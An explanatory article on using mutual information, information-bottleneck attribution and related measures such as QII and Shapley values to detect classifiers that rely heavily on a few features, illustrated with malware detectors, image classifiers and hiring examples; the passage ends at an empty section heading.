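# Using mutual information to detect classifiers that depend too heavily on a few features

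## What it means for a classifier to depend on a few features

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or apps into malicious and harmless ones. Most classifiers today learn their sorting rule from examples, so no person writes it down. The rule may use thousands of properties of the input, or rely almost entirely on two or three. A classifier that relies on two or three can be very accurate while those properties stay informative, but it fails when they are missing or someone deliberately alters them. Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures how much information one variable provides about another. Researchers can compute it between each property of the input and the classifier's decision to look for this kind of dependence before it causes a failure.

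Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. They trained a malware detector on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese app markets. Like Drebin, a widely used Android malware detector, it represented each app by the permissions, system calls and web addresses that occur in it. The detector classified 99.4% of apps correctly, but one of the five features that counted most towards classifying an app as harmless was the address play.google.com, which has no bearing on whether an app does damage. All the harmless apps came from Google Play and none of the malicious ones did, so any feature that distinguished the two sources also distinguished harmless apps from malicious ones.

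Arp and colleagues then took malicious apps from Google Play as well and retrained the detector. Recall, the share of malicious apps that a detector catches, fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. Malware that got into Google's store may be harder to detect, so losing the shortcut may not explain the whole drop. The original detector also didn't depend on the shortcut alone, since the retrained version still caught most malicious apps without it.

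### Why accuracy does not reveal the dependence

Accuracy is the number of correct decisions divided by the total number of decisions. Between those two versions of the detector, it fell from 99.4% to 98.0%, a change that few people would notice. The drop was small partly because there were ten harmless apps for each malicious one. For every thousand malicious apps, the detector missed 36 before and 154 after, but the 118 extra misses were only a small part of 11,000 decisions. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the extreme example of a city where snow falls on 25 days in a century. A model that predicts "no snow" there every day is right 99.93% of the time but has no predictive power.

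Reporting recall as well as accuracy solves that problem but leaves a more serious one. Recall was also high, at 96.4%, but only when the malicious apps came from the Chinese markets. Developers usually set aside part of their collected examples for testing and train on the rest. Any coincidence that runs through the collection therefore appears in both parts, and a classifier that exploits it scores well on both. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on surgical ink marks around lesions that doctors had already judged cancerous. The network is supposed to help doctors make that judgement, so in use, the lesions would not yet have these marks.

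They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many different classifiers that do equally well on the set-aside examples. If the score is the only criterion, chance determines which of these classifiers training returns. Changing only the random seed, the arbitrary number that fixes where training starts, produced classifiers with equal scores but different shortcuts. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) similarly found that two established image classifiers were accurate on the same task but relied on different properties of the images. A classifier can score well even when its inputs leave out most of what the task is about. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024), a simple classifier scored high at finding security flaws in program code using only word counts, which don't show what the code does.

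Testing a classifier on a dataset left out of training can expose some of this. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) studied classifiers that detect malicious prompts, meaning texts that try to get a language model to break its rules or to obey instructions hidden in an email or a web page. One classifier reached an AUC of 0.997 on set-aside prompts from the datasets used in training. AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen malicious prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUC was 0.912. Several of the datasets held only malicious prompts and several only harmless ones, so a classifier could label those prompts correctly just by recognising the dataset. However, some gap remained on the datasets that held both kinds.

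Fomin's test needs a second source of data in which the coincidence no longer holds, and somebody has to think of collecting it. Measuring which features the classifier's decisions are associated with requires only the classifier and a supply of inputs.

### Features, outputs and attributions

A feature is one input that a classifier can use. For a spam filter, Google's examples include the words in the email, the sender's address and the time of day. The output is what the classifier returns, which may be a class ("spam"), a score, or a probability for each class. The label is the correct answer. The output and label are easy to confuse because they match when the classifier is right. But a feature can provide a lot of information about the output and very little about the label, which happens whenever a classifier relies on something irrelevant.

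The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes a training stage, in which the training algorithm receives labeled examples, from a deployment stage, in which the trained model receives new inputs without labels. The input distribution describes how often each kind of input occurs at a given stage. It can differ between the two stages, and an attacker can deliberately change it by editing inputs.

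What counts as a feature depends on the classifier and the level at which we describe it. In a table of patients, each column is a feature. In an image, a feature may be a pixel. The malware detector Drebin uses more than a million features, each of which is 1 if a particular string, such as the permission to send text messages, occurs in the app and 0 otherwise. Other malware detectors read the raw bytes of a program file, so each byte is a feature. Features can also be properties inside a network. Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts a language model's internal activity into a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Ideally, each entry in the list stands for a single concept. For one model the list had 131,072 entries. Depending on the model, between 28% and 44% of the most influential entries were shortcuts tied to particular datasets.

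"Few" only has a meaning once we choose a level of description, whether pixels or internal properties. A classifier that relies on a single internal property, such as fur texture, may use thousands of pixels to compute it.

An attribution is a set of numbers, one per feature, that states how much each feature contributes to the output. For a linear classifier like Drebin the numbers are there to read off. Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, write its score as

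f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

where each x is a feature, each w the weight that training gave it, and b a constant. Every string present in the app adds its weight, which may be negative, and the verdict is "malware" if the total is zero or more. Deep networks have no single weight per feature, so researchers have to estimate the contributions. Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, did so for two networks that read Windows programs byte by byte. Their method, integrated gradients, begins with an empty file, moves towards the real program in small steps, and accumulates how strongly the output responds to each byte along the way. Empty padding between the sections of harmless programs took about 26% of the attribution in one network and 41% in the other, measured by squared size.

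A classifier depends on a few features when most of its total attribution falls on them. Melis and colleagues describe this as typical of malware detectors, and note that researchers have shown it for spam filters too. It is a separate fault from depending on the wrong features. A detector may rely on hundreds of irrelevant bytes, or on just two features that do indicate malice. Arp and colleagues add that whether a correlation counts as spurious depends on what the system is for. The two faults often occur together, as with play.google.com, but measuring how few features a decision depends on does not show whether they are the right ones.

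### Entropy and mutual information

Integrated gradients explain one decision at a time, giving one number per feature. Mutual information also gives one number per feature, but it describes the classifier's behaviour over a whole input distribution. It is defined using a measure of uncertainty.

Pinkard and Waller (2022), in *A visual introduction to information theory*, treat gaining information and losing uncertainty as the same thing. Learning a fact that rules out half of the probability yields one bit. An outcome with probability p therefore carries log₂(1/p) bits, and rare outcomes carry more than common ones. Entropy is the average of this over all outcomes. For a classifier's output F,

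H(F) = Σ p(f) × log₂(1/p(f))

where the sum runs over the possible outputs f. A filter that flags half of all emails has an output entropy of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin. A filter that flags everything has an entropy of 0, because nobody needs to look at its output to know what it is.

Conditional entropy, H(F|X), is the uncertainty about F that remains, on average, once the value of a feature X is known. Mutual information is the difference:

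I(X;F) = H(F) − H(F|X)

It is zero only when the feature and the output are statistically independent, and it can never exceed the entropy of either.

Suppose a word appears in half of all emails, and a spam filter flags 90% of the emails that contain it and 10% of those that do not. The mail then divides as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Word present | 45% | 5% |
| Word absent | 5% | 45% |

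The filter flags 45% + 5% = 50% of all emails, so the output entropy is 1 bit. Now suppose the word is known to be present. The output is then "flagged" with probability 0.9 and "not flagged" with probability 0.1, and the uncertainty that remains is

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits

If the word is absent, the two probabilities swap and the entropy is again 0.469 bits, so the average is also 0.469 bits. The mutual information between the word and the output is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

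Knowing whether this one word is present removes slightly more than half of the uncertainty about what the filter will do. Someone who guessed the filter's decision from the word alone would be right nine times in ten, but a blind guess would already be right five times in ten. The calculation doesn't use the label, so the result would be the same for an excellent filter and for one that flags the wrong mail. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) measures the information that the output shares with the label, which is a measure of success, similar to accuracy. The 0.531 depends on the mailbox as well as the filter, so the same filter would have a different figure on a different mix of emails.

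The missing 0.469 bits must come from somewhere. If the filter always gives the same verdict on the same email, they come from the rest of the email, and conditional mutual information expresses this. It is the information that a feature and the output still share once some other feature Z is known:

I(X;F|Z) = H(F|Z) − H(F|X,Z)

Let Z be the word and X the rest of the email. Knowing the word leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty and knowing the whole email leaves none, so X provides 0.469 bits of information beyond what Z provides.

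Knowing a third variable can either lower or raise the information that two others share. *Anatomy of a Bit* (James, Ellison and Crutchfield, 2011) gives the standard example of an increase. Two independent coin flips share no information. If a third variable records whether the flips differ, then once its value is known, either flip determines the other, so the two flips share one bit.

### From information to fragility

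These quantities may help find classifiers that depend too heavily on a few features. The method has three steps, and each is open to doubt.

1. Measure how much information each feature carries about the output. A feature can score high merely because it accompanies something else that the classifier reads, and in *Explainability and Adversarial Robustness for RNNs* (2019), on detecting attacks in network traffic, the protocol field scored high although accuracy was identical without it.

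2. See how concentrated the information is, that is, whether most of it falls on a few features. Features can repeat one another or matter only in combination, so their separate figures need not add up to a total that anyone can divide into shares.

3. Infer from high concentration that the classifier is fragile, meaning that some stated kind of change to the input easily alters its decision. Melis and colleagues began from this intuition and found support for it in Android malware detectors, but a classifier that withstands large changes to a few features may still give way to small changes in many.

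## Mutual information between a feature and the model's output

The 0.531 bits computed for the spam filter are an example of a score that can be computed for any trained classifier. For a fixed classifier with features X₁ to Xₙ, label Y and output Ŷ (F in the spam example), the score of feature Xᵢ is I(Xᵢ;Ŷ), the mutual information between that feature and the output. In *MCIR*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) base a ranking of a trained model's features on the same kind of quantity, and they use separate symbols for the model's output and the true target.

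### The output and the label

In machine learning, developers more often use the information that a feature shares with the label, I(Xᵢ;Y). *Learning to Explain* (2018) describes this as a popular criterion for feature selection, in which a developer keeps the subset of features that shares the most information with the label. Developers can select features this way before any model exists. The selected features could help a model predict the label, but the model they then train may not use them.

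Suppose half the apps in a collection are malicious. Feature A, a permission, and feature B, a web address, each match the label in 90% of the apps, and their errors are independent. Training happens to produce a classifier that outputs the value of B and doesn't use A. The classifier is then used on apps from other stores, where A still matches the label in 90% of apps but B matches it in only 60%.

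| | In the collection | In use |
|---|---|---|
| A and the label, I(A;Y) | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits |
| B and the label, I(B;Y) | 0.531 bits | 0.029 bits |
| A and the output, I(A;Ŷ) | 0.320 bits | 0.019 bits |
| B and the output, I(B;Ŷ) | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. Feature selection gives no warning, since A and B have identical label scores in the only data the developer has. The output scores differ from the start. B has the maximum of 1 bit and keeps it after B has lost nearly all its value for the task. (A shares 0.320 bits with the output without being read, because both tend to agree with the label.)

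A model can ignore an informative feature because another feature already supplies the same information, as B does here. The model may also be unable to use the feature. A linear classifier, for example, adds up one term per feature, so it cannot represent a feature that matters only in combination with others. The cause may also be chance, as with the classifiers of D'Amour and colleagues that differed only in their random seed. When a model relies on a weak feature, it is usually because the feature was informative in the training data, like play.google.com in the collection of Arp and colleagues.

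### Properties of the score

The mutual information between two variables is zero only if they are independent. A correlation coefficient measures how well a straight line fits, so it can be zero even when the variables are closely related. Suppose emails are short, medium or long with equal probability, and a filter flags the short and long ones. The correlation between length and output is zero, but length completely determines the output, so their mutual information is 0.918 bits, the output's full entropy. *InfoCons* (2025), a paper on explaining classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds, likewise describes mutual information as capturing all nonlinear relationships between two variables.

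Renaming a feature's values or changing their units does not affect its mutual information with the output. Converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit, or swapping the names of the two classes, leaves every probability in the calculation the same. By contrast, a weight in a linear classifier becomes a thousand times smaller when a column changes from kilometres to metres. The drawback is that the score does not show the direction of the relationship, so a word that always gets an email flagged can have the same score as a word that always gets it cleared.

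The score can't exceed H(Xᵢ) or H(Ŷ), and both limits matter in practice. A string that occurs in 1% of apps has an entropy of 0.081 bits, so it can never score more than that, even if it determines the output wherever it occurs. A detector that flags one app in eleven has an output entropy of 0.44 bits, so none of its features can score higher than that. To compare classifiers that flag different shares of their inputs, we would first have to divide each score by the classifier's own H(Ŷ).

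For a deterministic classifier, one that always returns the same output for the same input, all the features together carry exactly H(Ŷ). Knowing every feature leaves no uncertainty, so

I(X₁,…,Xₙ;Ŷ) = H(Ŷ) − 0 = H(Ŷ)

When the output is the predicted class, the features together determine it, so their joint mutual information with the output equals its entropy, H(Ŷ). *Learning to Explain* instead treats a model as a probability distribution over outputs, given the input. If a filter gives an email a 90% chance of being spam and we draw its output at random with those odds, some uncertainty remains even when we know the whole email, so the joint mutual information is less than H(Ŷ).

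### Three classifiers on three bits

The single-feature scores need not add up to the joint total. The classifiers below, which take three independent, fair bits, illustrate this. All eight inputs are equally likely, and each classifier returns 1 for four of them, so H(Ŷ) is 1 bit.

The copy classifier returns the first bit. That bit determines the output, and knowing the other two doesn't help predict it, so the scores are 1, 0 and 0.

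Majority vote returns the value that occurs at least twice. If the first bit is 1, the output is 1 unless both other bits are 0, which happens one time in four. The remaining uncertainty is

0.75 × log₂(1/0.75) + 0.25 × log₂(1/0.25) = 0.311 + 0.500 = 0.811 bits

It is the same if the first bit is 0. Each bit therefore scores 1 − 0.811 = 0.189.

The parity of three bits is 1 when the number of ones is odd. If the first bit is 1, the output depends on whether the other two bits are equal, which is equally likely to be true or false. Knowing any one bit doesn't reduce uncertainty about the output, so all three mutual information scores are 0.

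| Classifier | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | Sum | All three jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 0.189 | 0.189 | 0.189 | 0.566 | 1 |
| Parity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For the copy classifier, the scores describe the dependence perfectly. For majority vote, they correctly show an even spread, but their sum is 0.434 bits less than the output's entropy. For parity, they don't detect the dependence at all. Changing any one bit always reverses the output, yet every score is zero, as it would be for a classifier that flips a coin. Even two of the bits together carry no information about the output.

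These bits are independent, so correlation between features does not explain the failure. *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (2020) notes that mutual information is in general only correlational, but proves that it equals information flow, a measure of causal influence, in a model whose inputs are independent. The single-feature score misses parity even in this case. Dividing the jointly provided bit of information among the features requires an additional rule, such as Shapley values, which average what each feature adds over all the orders in which one could learn them.

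### From averages to single predictions

I(Xᵢ;Ŷ) is an average over inputs, so it can be low even for a feature that determines the output in a few cases. Suppose a detector flags half of all apps, and a string that occurs in 1% of apps always causes it to flag them. The mutual information between the string's presence and the detector's output is only 0.010 bits.

Pointwise mutual information measures the association between one value of the feature and one output:

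PMI(x;ŷ) = log₂( p(ŷ|x) / p(ŷ) )

Pointwise mutual information is positive when a feature's value makes the output more likely and negative when it makes the output less likely. For a flagged app that contains the string, it is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. In the spam example, it is log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.848 bits for an email that contains the word and is flagged, and log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.322 bits for one that contains the word and isn't flagged. The average over all emails is the mutual information, 0.531 bits.

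*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) studies two ways to turn this into a single number for a feature value, whatever the output. Suppose a filter flags 1% of all mail but half of the mail that contains a certain word.

- The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the word moves the output's probabilities from their usual values. Here it is 2.33 bits, and it can never be negative.
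- The reduction in entropy measures how much easier the output has become to predict. Here the output has become harder to predict, as its entropy has risen from 0.08 bits to 1 bit, so the reduction is −0.92 bits.

Both measures give the ordinary mutual information when averaged over all inputs. The divergence seems better for finding dependence, because it is zero only if the feature's value leaves the output's probabilities unchanged.

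*Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (Yi, Kim and colleagues, 2020) applies pointwise mutual information to images. It compares the probability of a class given the whole image with its probability given everything except one 8-by-8-pixel patch. In one example, a classifier mistook a parachute for a balloon. The orange fabric had positive values, meaning it was evidence for "balloon", and the ropes had negative values.

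A classifier cannot process an image with a missing patch, so the patch must be filled, and the choice of filling can distort the result. In a photograph of a bird, the classifier gave the correct species a probability of 0.44. When Yi and colleagues filled a patch of background with random values from a normal distribution, the probability fell to 0.16. When they did the same to the bird, it fell only to 0.19. The background patch had a large effect because the random values made the image unlike the training images, not because the background was important. They therefore trained a second network to generate plausible patches from the surrounding pixels, and averaged the classifier's outputs over several of these patches. With these fillings, changing the background made little difference.

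The values are conditional on the rest of the image. A patch gets a value near zero if it can be predicted from its surroundings, even if the classifier uses it. Yi and colleagues therefore remove patches rather than single pixels.

### Information bottleneck attribution

*Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) measures information inside the network. Its method adapts the information bottleneck, a principle for finding a summary that keeps as little information as possible about the input while still predicting the label. The method leaves the trained network unchanged and processes each image as follows.

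1. Choose a layer that still preserves the image's layout, and record its activations R, the numbers it passes on to the next layer.

2. Replace part of each activation with random noise ε:

   Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

When λ = 1, the activation passes through unchanged, and when λ = 0, noise replaces it entirely. The noise has the activation's usual mean and variance, so later layers receive values of about the usual size.

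3. Measure how much information gets through, as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of Z for this image and that of pure noise. For an activation one standard deviation above its mean, this comes to 0.64 bits at λ = 0.5 and to nothing at λ = 0.

4. Adjust the λ values to minimise

   classification loss + β × information passed

   where β sets the price of a bit. All λ values start at about 0.993, so almost everything passes at first. Schulz and colleagues take ten optimisation steps, each on ten copies of the image with different noise.

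5. Add up the bits at each position in the layer and stretch the resulting map to the size of the image.

In a picture of monkeys, the map assigned up to 3 bits per pixel to the faces and almost none to a tree. The map measures how much of the layer's activity can pass through the noise without changing the classification, which is a different quantity from I(Xᵢ;Ŷ). Its values are therefore not limited by the output entropy H(Ŷ), which is at most 10 bits for a classifier with 1,000 classes and would be exceeded by four pixels at 3 bits each.

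The divergence in step 3 never underestimates the mutual information between R and Z. A region that scores zero therefore passes no information, and the network can reach its decision without it. Schulz and colleagues point out that the network may still use the region when no noise is added, and that the method may discard some of the evidence when an image contains the same object several times. Because the method searches for a small set of regions that is enough for the decision, a classifier that uses plenty of redundant evidence may appear to depend too heavily on a few regions.

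Schulz and colleagues compared the maps with those of ten other methods on two image classifiers. One test replaced parts of the image in order of attribution, once from the highest and once from the lowest, and measured the gap between the two resulting curves. On the network ResNet-50, with tiles of 8 by 8 pixels, the bottleneck scored 0.572, the best other method 0.565 and integrated gradients 0.401. Schulz and colleagues tuned their own settings on this test but took the other methods' settings from the original papers, so the lead of 0.007 is weak evidence that the bottleneck is better.

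The bottleneck did much better at locating the object. On ResNet-50, 62% of its highest-scoring pixels fell inside the box that people had drawn around the object, compared with 47% for the best competing method. But this test assumes the network relies on the object. If a network recognises locomotives by the tracks, an example from Schulz and colleagues, an accurate map would highlight the tracks and score badly.

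### Later versions of the bottleneck

*Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) extended the method to text, where it outperformed integrated gradients on four datasets. *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023) adapted it to CLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a caption match. *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences* (2025) adapted it to video. Researchers have also recently tried to fix weaknesses in the original method.

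One weakness of the method is that its explanation of a decision can change with the layer chosen. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* by running the method on different layers of the same network. For one image, the map from an early layer highlighted a barrel, while the maps from two later layers highlighted the top and the bottom of some wheels. No layer was consistently best, so they added noise to many layers at once, with one shared λ for each image patch. They tested the maps by deleting pixels, which should lower the class probability quickly, and by inserting them, which should raise it quickly. On a standard vision transformer, the deletion score improved from 17.2 to 13.0 (lower is better) and the insertion score from 59.1 to 62.6.

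In *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) object to the noise, which makes results vary between runs, and to β, which can change the explanation completely. They add that bits are never negative, so the map cannot show evidence against a class. Their version shrinks the noise to nothing, scales all activations together from 0 to 1, and adds up how strongly the match between image and caption responds along the way. This is close to integrated gradients applied to a middle layer, and the result is no longer in bits. On captioned web images, keeping only the highest-scoring parts of the text lowered the match by 0.27, compared with 1.71 for the 2023 method. The results still depend on arbitrary settings, as the drop of 0.27 rose to 0.47 with twenty steps instead of ten, and to 1.28 with an earlier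 layer.

Huang, Liu and Jiao (2026), in *TIB*, found a problem that affects all these explanations of image-caption models. The bottleneck must preserve information about the caption, but in real data, captions often don't fit their images. The method still has to find some region that "explains" the match, and according to their analysis, the maps become increasingly concentrated and unstable. A concentrated map is therefore not proof that the model depends on only a few features. To address the problem, they add a network that estimates how unreliable each image-caption pair is and relaxes the requirement to preserve the caption accordingly.

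They tested it on images in which people had marked the object the caption refers to, and measured how much the map overlapped the marked area.

| Method | Fitting captions | Altered captions |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck for CLIP (2023) | 14.2% | 8.7% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| Huang and colleagues | 16.3% | 11.8% |

The overlap is low for every method, and Zhu and colleagues' version comes last, even though it beat the 2023 method on most of their own measures. The best bottleneck evidently depends on the test.

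*Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) moves further from the original idea. It penalises the size and randomness of the mask that selects parts of the series, instead of estimating mutual information between the input and its compressed version. Another option is to build the bottleneck into the model from the start. *Interpretability with full complexity by constraining feature information* (2022) adds a training penalty for each bit the model uses about each feature, and *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) applies a similar penalty to communication between image patches in a vision transformer. This measures the information for each feature or channel, but in a model trained with the penalty, which may depend on different features from the classifier already in use.

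### Comparison with gradient attributions

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes very slightly. It describes the classifier at a single point, so it can be zero for a decisive feature if the output has levelled off there. Integrated gradients avoid this by adding up gradients along a path, but the result depends on the baseline where the path starts and on the inputs it passes through.

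Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, demonstrated this with a function of two features that had a single bump. They moved the bump while computing attributions for a fixed point far from it. The attributions changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the straight line between the baseline and the point. Their own method, Reveal-IG, starts with a wide spread of possible inputs, gradually narrows it to the actual one, and adds up the changes in the average output. With this method, the effect was weaker but did not disappear.

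Reveal-IG combines gradients with information by revealing a little more about the input at each step. It was best or second best on every measure Murphy and Shrestha used for images. On three tabular datasets, KernelSHAP, an older method based on Shapley values, was better at predicting whether a feature raises or lowers the output. Reveal-IG took about 1.5 seconds per explanation on these datasets, compared with 1 to 3 milliseconds for KernelSHAP.

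The methods also differ in how much access to the classifier they need.

| Method | What the result is sensitive to | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| I(Xᵢ;Ŷ) | The mix of inputs | Many inputs and their outputs |
| Pointwise maps of Yi and colleagues | The patches used as filling | Output probabilities and a patch generator |
| Bottleneck attribution | The layer, β and the noise | Internal activations and gradients |
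| Plain gradients | The slope at one point | Gradients |
| Integrated gradients | The baseline and the path | Gradients |

An outside auditor who can only submit inputs and collect outputs can estimate I(Xᵢ;Ŷ), with some error because the sample is limited. The measure also works for decision trees, which have no useful gradients. Someone with full access to a network can compute a gradient in one pass, whereas the bottleneck requires one optimisation per explanation, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes.

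Gradients are also likely to overstate how many features a decision rests on, while bottlenecks are likely to understate it. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) finds that small irregularities in the gradient can spread attribution over many pixels that provide little or no evidence for the prediction. A bottleneck discards redundant evidence, so it can leave out features that the decision does rest on.

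## The difference between association and use

Mutual information measures the statistical association between a feature and a classifier's output. It does not measure whether the classifier uses the feature, meaning that the output changes when that feature alone changes. When features are correlated, the output can be associated with a feature the classifier doesn't use. In the malware example with two features, feature A shared 0.320 bits with the output of a classifier that never read it.

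*Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) illustrates the difference with a moving company that uses a classifier to help decide whom to hire. The classifier's inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which are correlated with each other and with the hiring decisions. Whether the company is discriminating may depend on which of the two the classifier uses, since an employer may be able to defend a lifting requirement as a business necessity.

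Suppose half the applicants are men, 80% of the men and 20% of the women can lift the weights, and the classifier picks exactly those who can. Knowing an applicant's gender lowers the uncertainty about the decision from 1 bit to 0.722 bits, so the mutual information between gender and the decision is 0.278 bits. Yet the classifier would make the same decisions if someone scrambled the gender column. A classifier that ignored lifting ability and picked 80% of the men and 20% of the women at random would have the same mutual information.

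### Withholding gender from a classifier

Datta and colleagues tested this on two datasets. The first, called adult, comes from US census records, and the classifier predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The second, called arrests, comes from a survey of Americans born between 1980 and 1984, and the classifier predicts whether a person has a history of arrests. They trained four types of classifier on each dataset, once with gender as an input and once without it. For each classifier, they computed the mutual information between gender and the output, as well as their own measure, quantitative input influence (QII), which the next subsection explains.

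| Dataset and classifier | Mutual information, gender supplied | Mutual information, gender withheld | QII, gender supplied | QII, gender withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.045 | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0 |
| Adult, support vector machine | 0.046 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0 |
| Adult, decision tree | 0.043 | 0.042 | 0.023 | 0 |
| Adult, tree ensemble | 0.044 | 0.043 | 0.012 | 0 |
| Arrests, logistic regression | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.135 | 0 |
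| Arrests, support vector machine | 0.047 | 0.053 | 0.149 | 0 |
| Arrests, decision tree | 0.054 | 0.051 | 0.116 | 0 |
| Arrests, tree ensemble | 0.053 | 0.052 | 0.109 | 0 |

Withholding gender hardly changed the mutual information, and in two cases increased it. Other columns, such as marital status, carry information about gender, so the output remained associated with it. The zeros in the last column hold by definition, since a classifier cannot respond to a feature it never receives. The results for the classifiers that did receive gender are more informative. On the adult data, their mutual information scores are almost identical, but the influence of gender is nearly four times as high for the support vector machine as for the tree ensemble.

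The two versions of each classifier were trained separately, so the one without gender may have learned to rely more on marital status and similar columns. The nearly equal scores therefore don't mean that gender had no effect on the version trained with it.

### Randomising one feature

For gender, QII works as follows.

1. Take a person from the dataset and record the classifier's output.

2. Pick a second person at random and copy only that person's gender into the first person's record.

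3. Run the classifier on the altered record.

4. Repeat this for many pairs and calculate how often the output changes.

In symbols, the influence of feature i is

QII(i) = P( c(X) ≠ c(X₋ᵢUᵢ) )

where c is the classifier, X is a real input, and X₋ᵢUᵢ is the same input with feature i replaced by an independent draw Uᵢ. The draw follows the feature's usual distribution but takes no account of the rest of the record. This breaks the correlation between gender and everything else, so any change in the output must come from gender.

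The 0.036 for logistic regression means the income prediction changed for 3.6% of people. About two-thirds of the people in the adult data are men, so a random draw changes a person's recorded gender only about 44% of the time. The prediction therefore changed for about 8% of the people whose recorded gender changed.

Datta and colleagues also allow quantities other than the individual decision, such as the share of women hired. In the moving company example above, randomising gender leaves that share at 20%, while randomising lifting ability raises it to 50%.

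An auditor can calculate association from a log of past inputs and decisions. To measure use by altering inputs, the auditor must be able to run the classifier. The calculation is usually fast. With 37,000 samples, it took Datta and colleagues less than a second for logistic regression but more than five minutes for the support vector machine.

### Mutual information after an intervention

The same randomisation gives a version of mutual information that measures use. Draw a value x for feature i from its usual distribution, insert it into a randomly chosen input, and record the output. The interventional mutual information is the mutual information between the inserted values and the outputs:

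I(Xᵢ→Ŷ) = Σ p(x) × p(ŷ|do(x)) × log₂( p(ŷ|do(x)) / p*(ŷ) )

The sum runs over all values x and outputs ŷ. The notation do(x), from Judea Pearl's work on causality, means that the feature has been set to x. So p(ŷ|do(x)) is the share of all inputs that get output ŷ once the feature is set to x, and p*(ŷ) is the average of these shares over the values of x. Ordinary mutual information instead uses p(ŷ|x), the share among inputs that already had the value x. Those inputs may differ from the others in many other ways, so correlated features can affect the score.

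For the moving company, the interventional score is 0 for gender and 1 bit for lifting ability. When features are independent, it equals ordinary mutual information, so it also misses parity. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, criticise it for this reason. They suggest treating the connection from a feature to the output as a wire. Cut the wire, feed the loose end with independent draws from the feature's usual distribution, and measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the system's original behaviour and its new behaviour. For a deterministic classifier, this comes to

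average of log₂(1/s)

where s is the probability, for a given input, that the output stays the same when the feature is redrawn. QII is the average of 1 − s, so the two measures score the same experiment differently.

The table compares the measures on the moving company and on two of the three-bit classifiers from the previous section. Conditional mutual information is calculated here given all the other features. QII is a probability, and the other scores are in bits.

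| | Mutual information | Conditional | Interventional | Cut wire | QII |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring, gender | 0.278 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hiring, lifting ability | 1 | 0.722 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Majority vote, each bit | 0.189 | 0.5 | 0.189 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Parity, each bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Conditional mutual information is zero for gender, detects parity, and requires no altered inputs, but it can understate use. Lifting ability gets only 0.722 bits because gender partly predicts it. If the other features completely determined lifting ability, the score would be zero even if the classifier used only lifting ability. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the cut-wire score equals the conditional mutual information plus a nonnegative term. That term is 0.278 bits for lifting ability, and it is zero when the features are independent.

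### Which inputs count as causes

Causal claims usually require knowledge of how the world works, and we may not know why gender and lifting ability are correlated. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) avoids this difficulty by distinguishing a person's true properties from the values entered into the program. Those values cause the output, however the properties are related. For example, we can change the gender field in a record without any theory about gender.

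The difference between association and use affects Shapley values, which are calculated from the classifier's average output when only some features are known. For observational Shapley values, the unknown features are given values that usually accompany the known ones. For interventional Shapley values, they are drawn without regard to the known ones. Suppose two binary features are always equal, each is 1 half the time, and the classifier returns the first. The classifier never uses the second feature, so its interventional Shapley value is 0, but its observational value is 0.25 when the features are 1 and −0.25 when they are 0.

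Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum tested observational and interventional Shapley values on linear models, where the true contribution of each feature is known, and the interventional values were more accurate. The original theory behind SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, called for the observational version, but the software used the interventional one as an approximation because it was easier to compute. They argue that the approximation was the right quantity to use, and warn against attempts to bring it closer to the observational version.

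### Inputs that never occur

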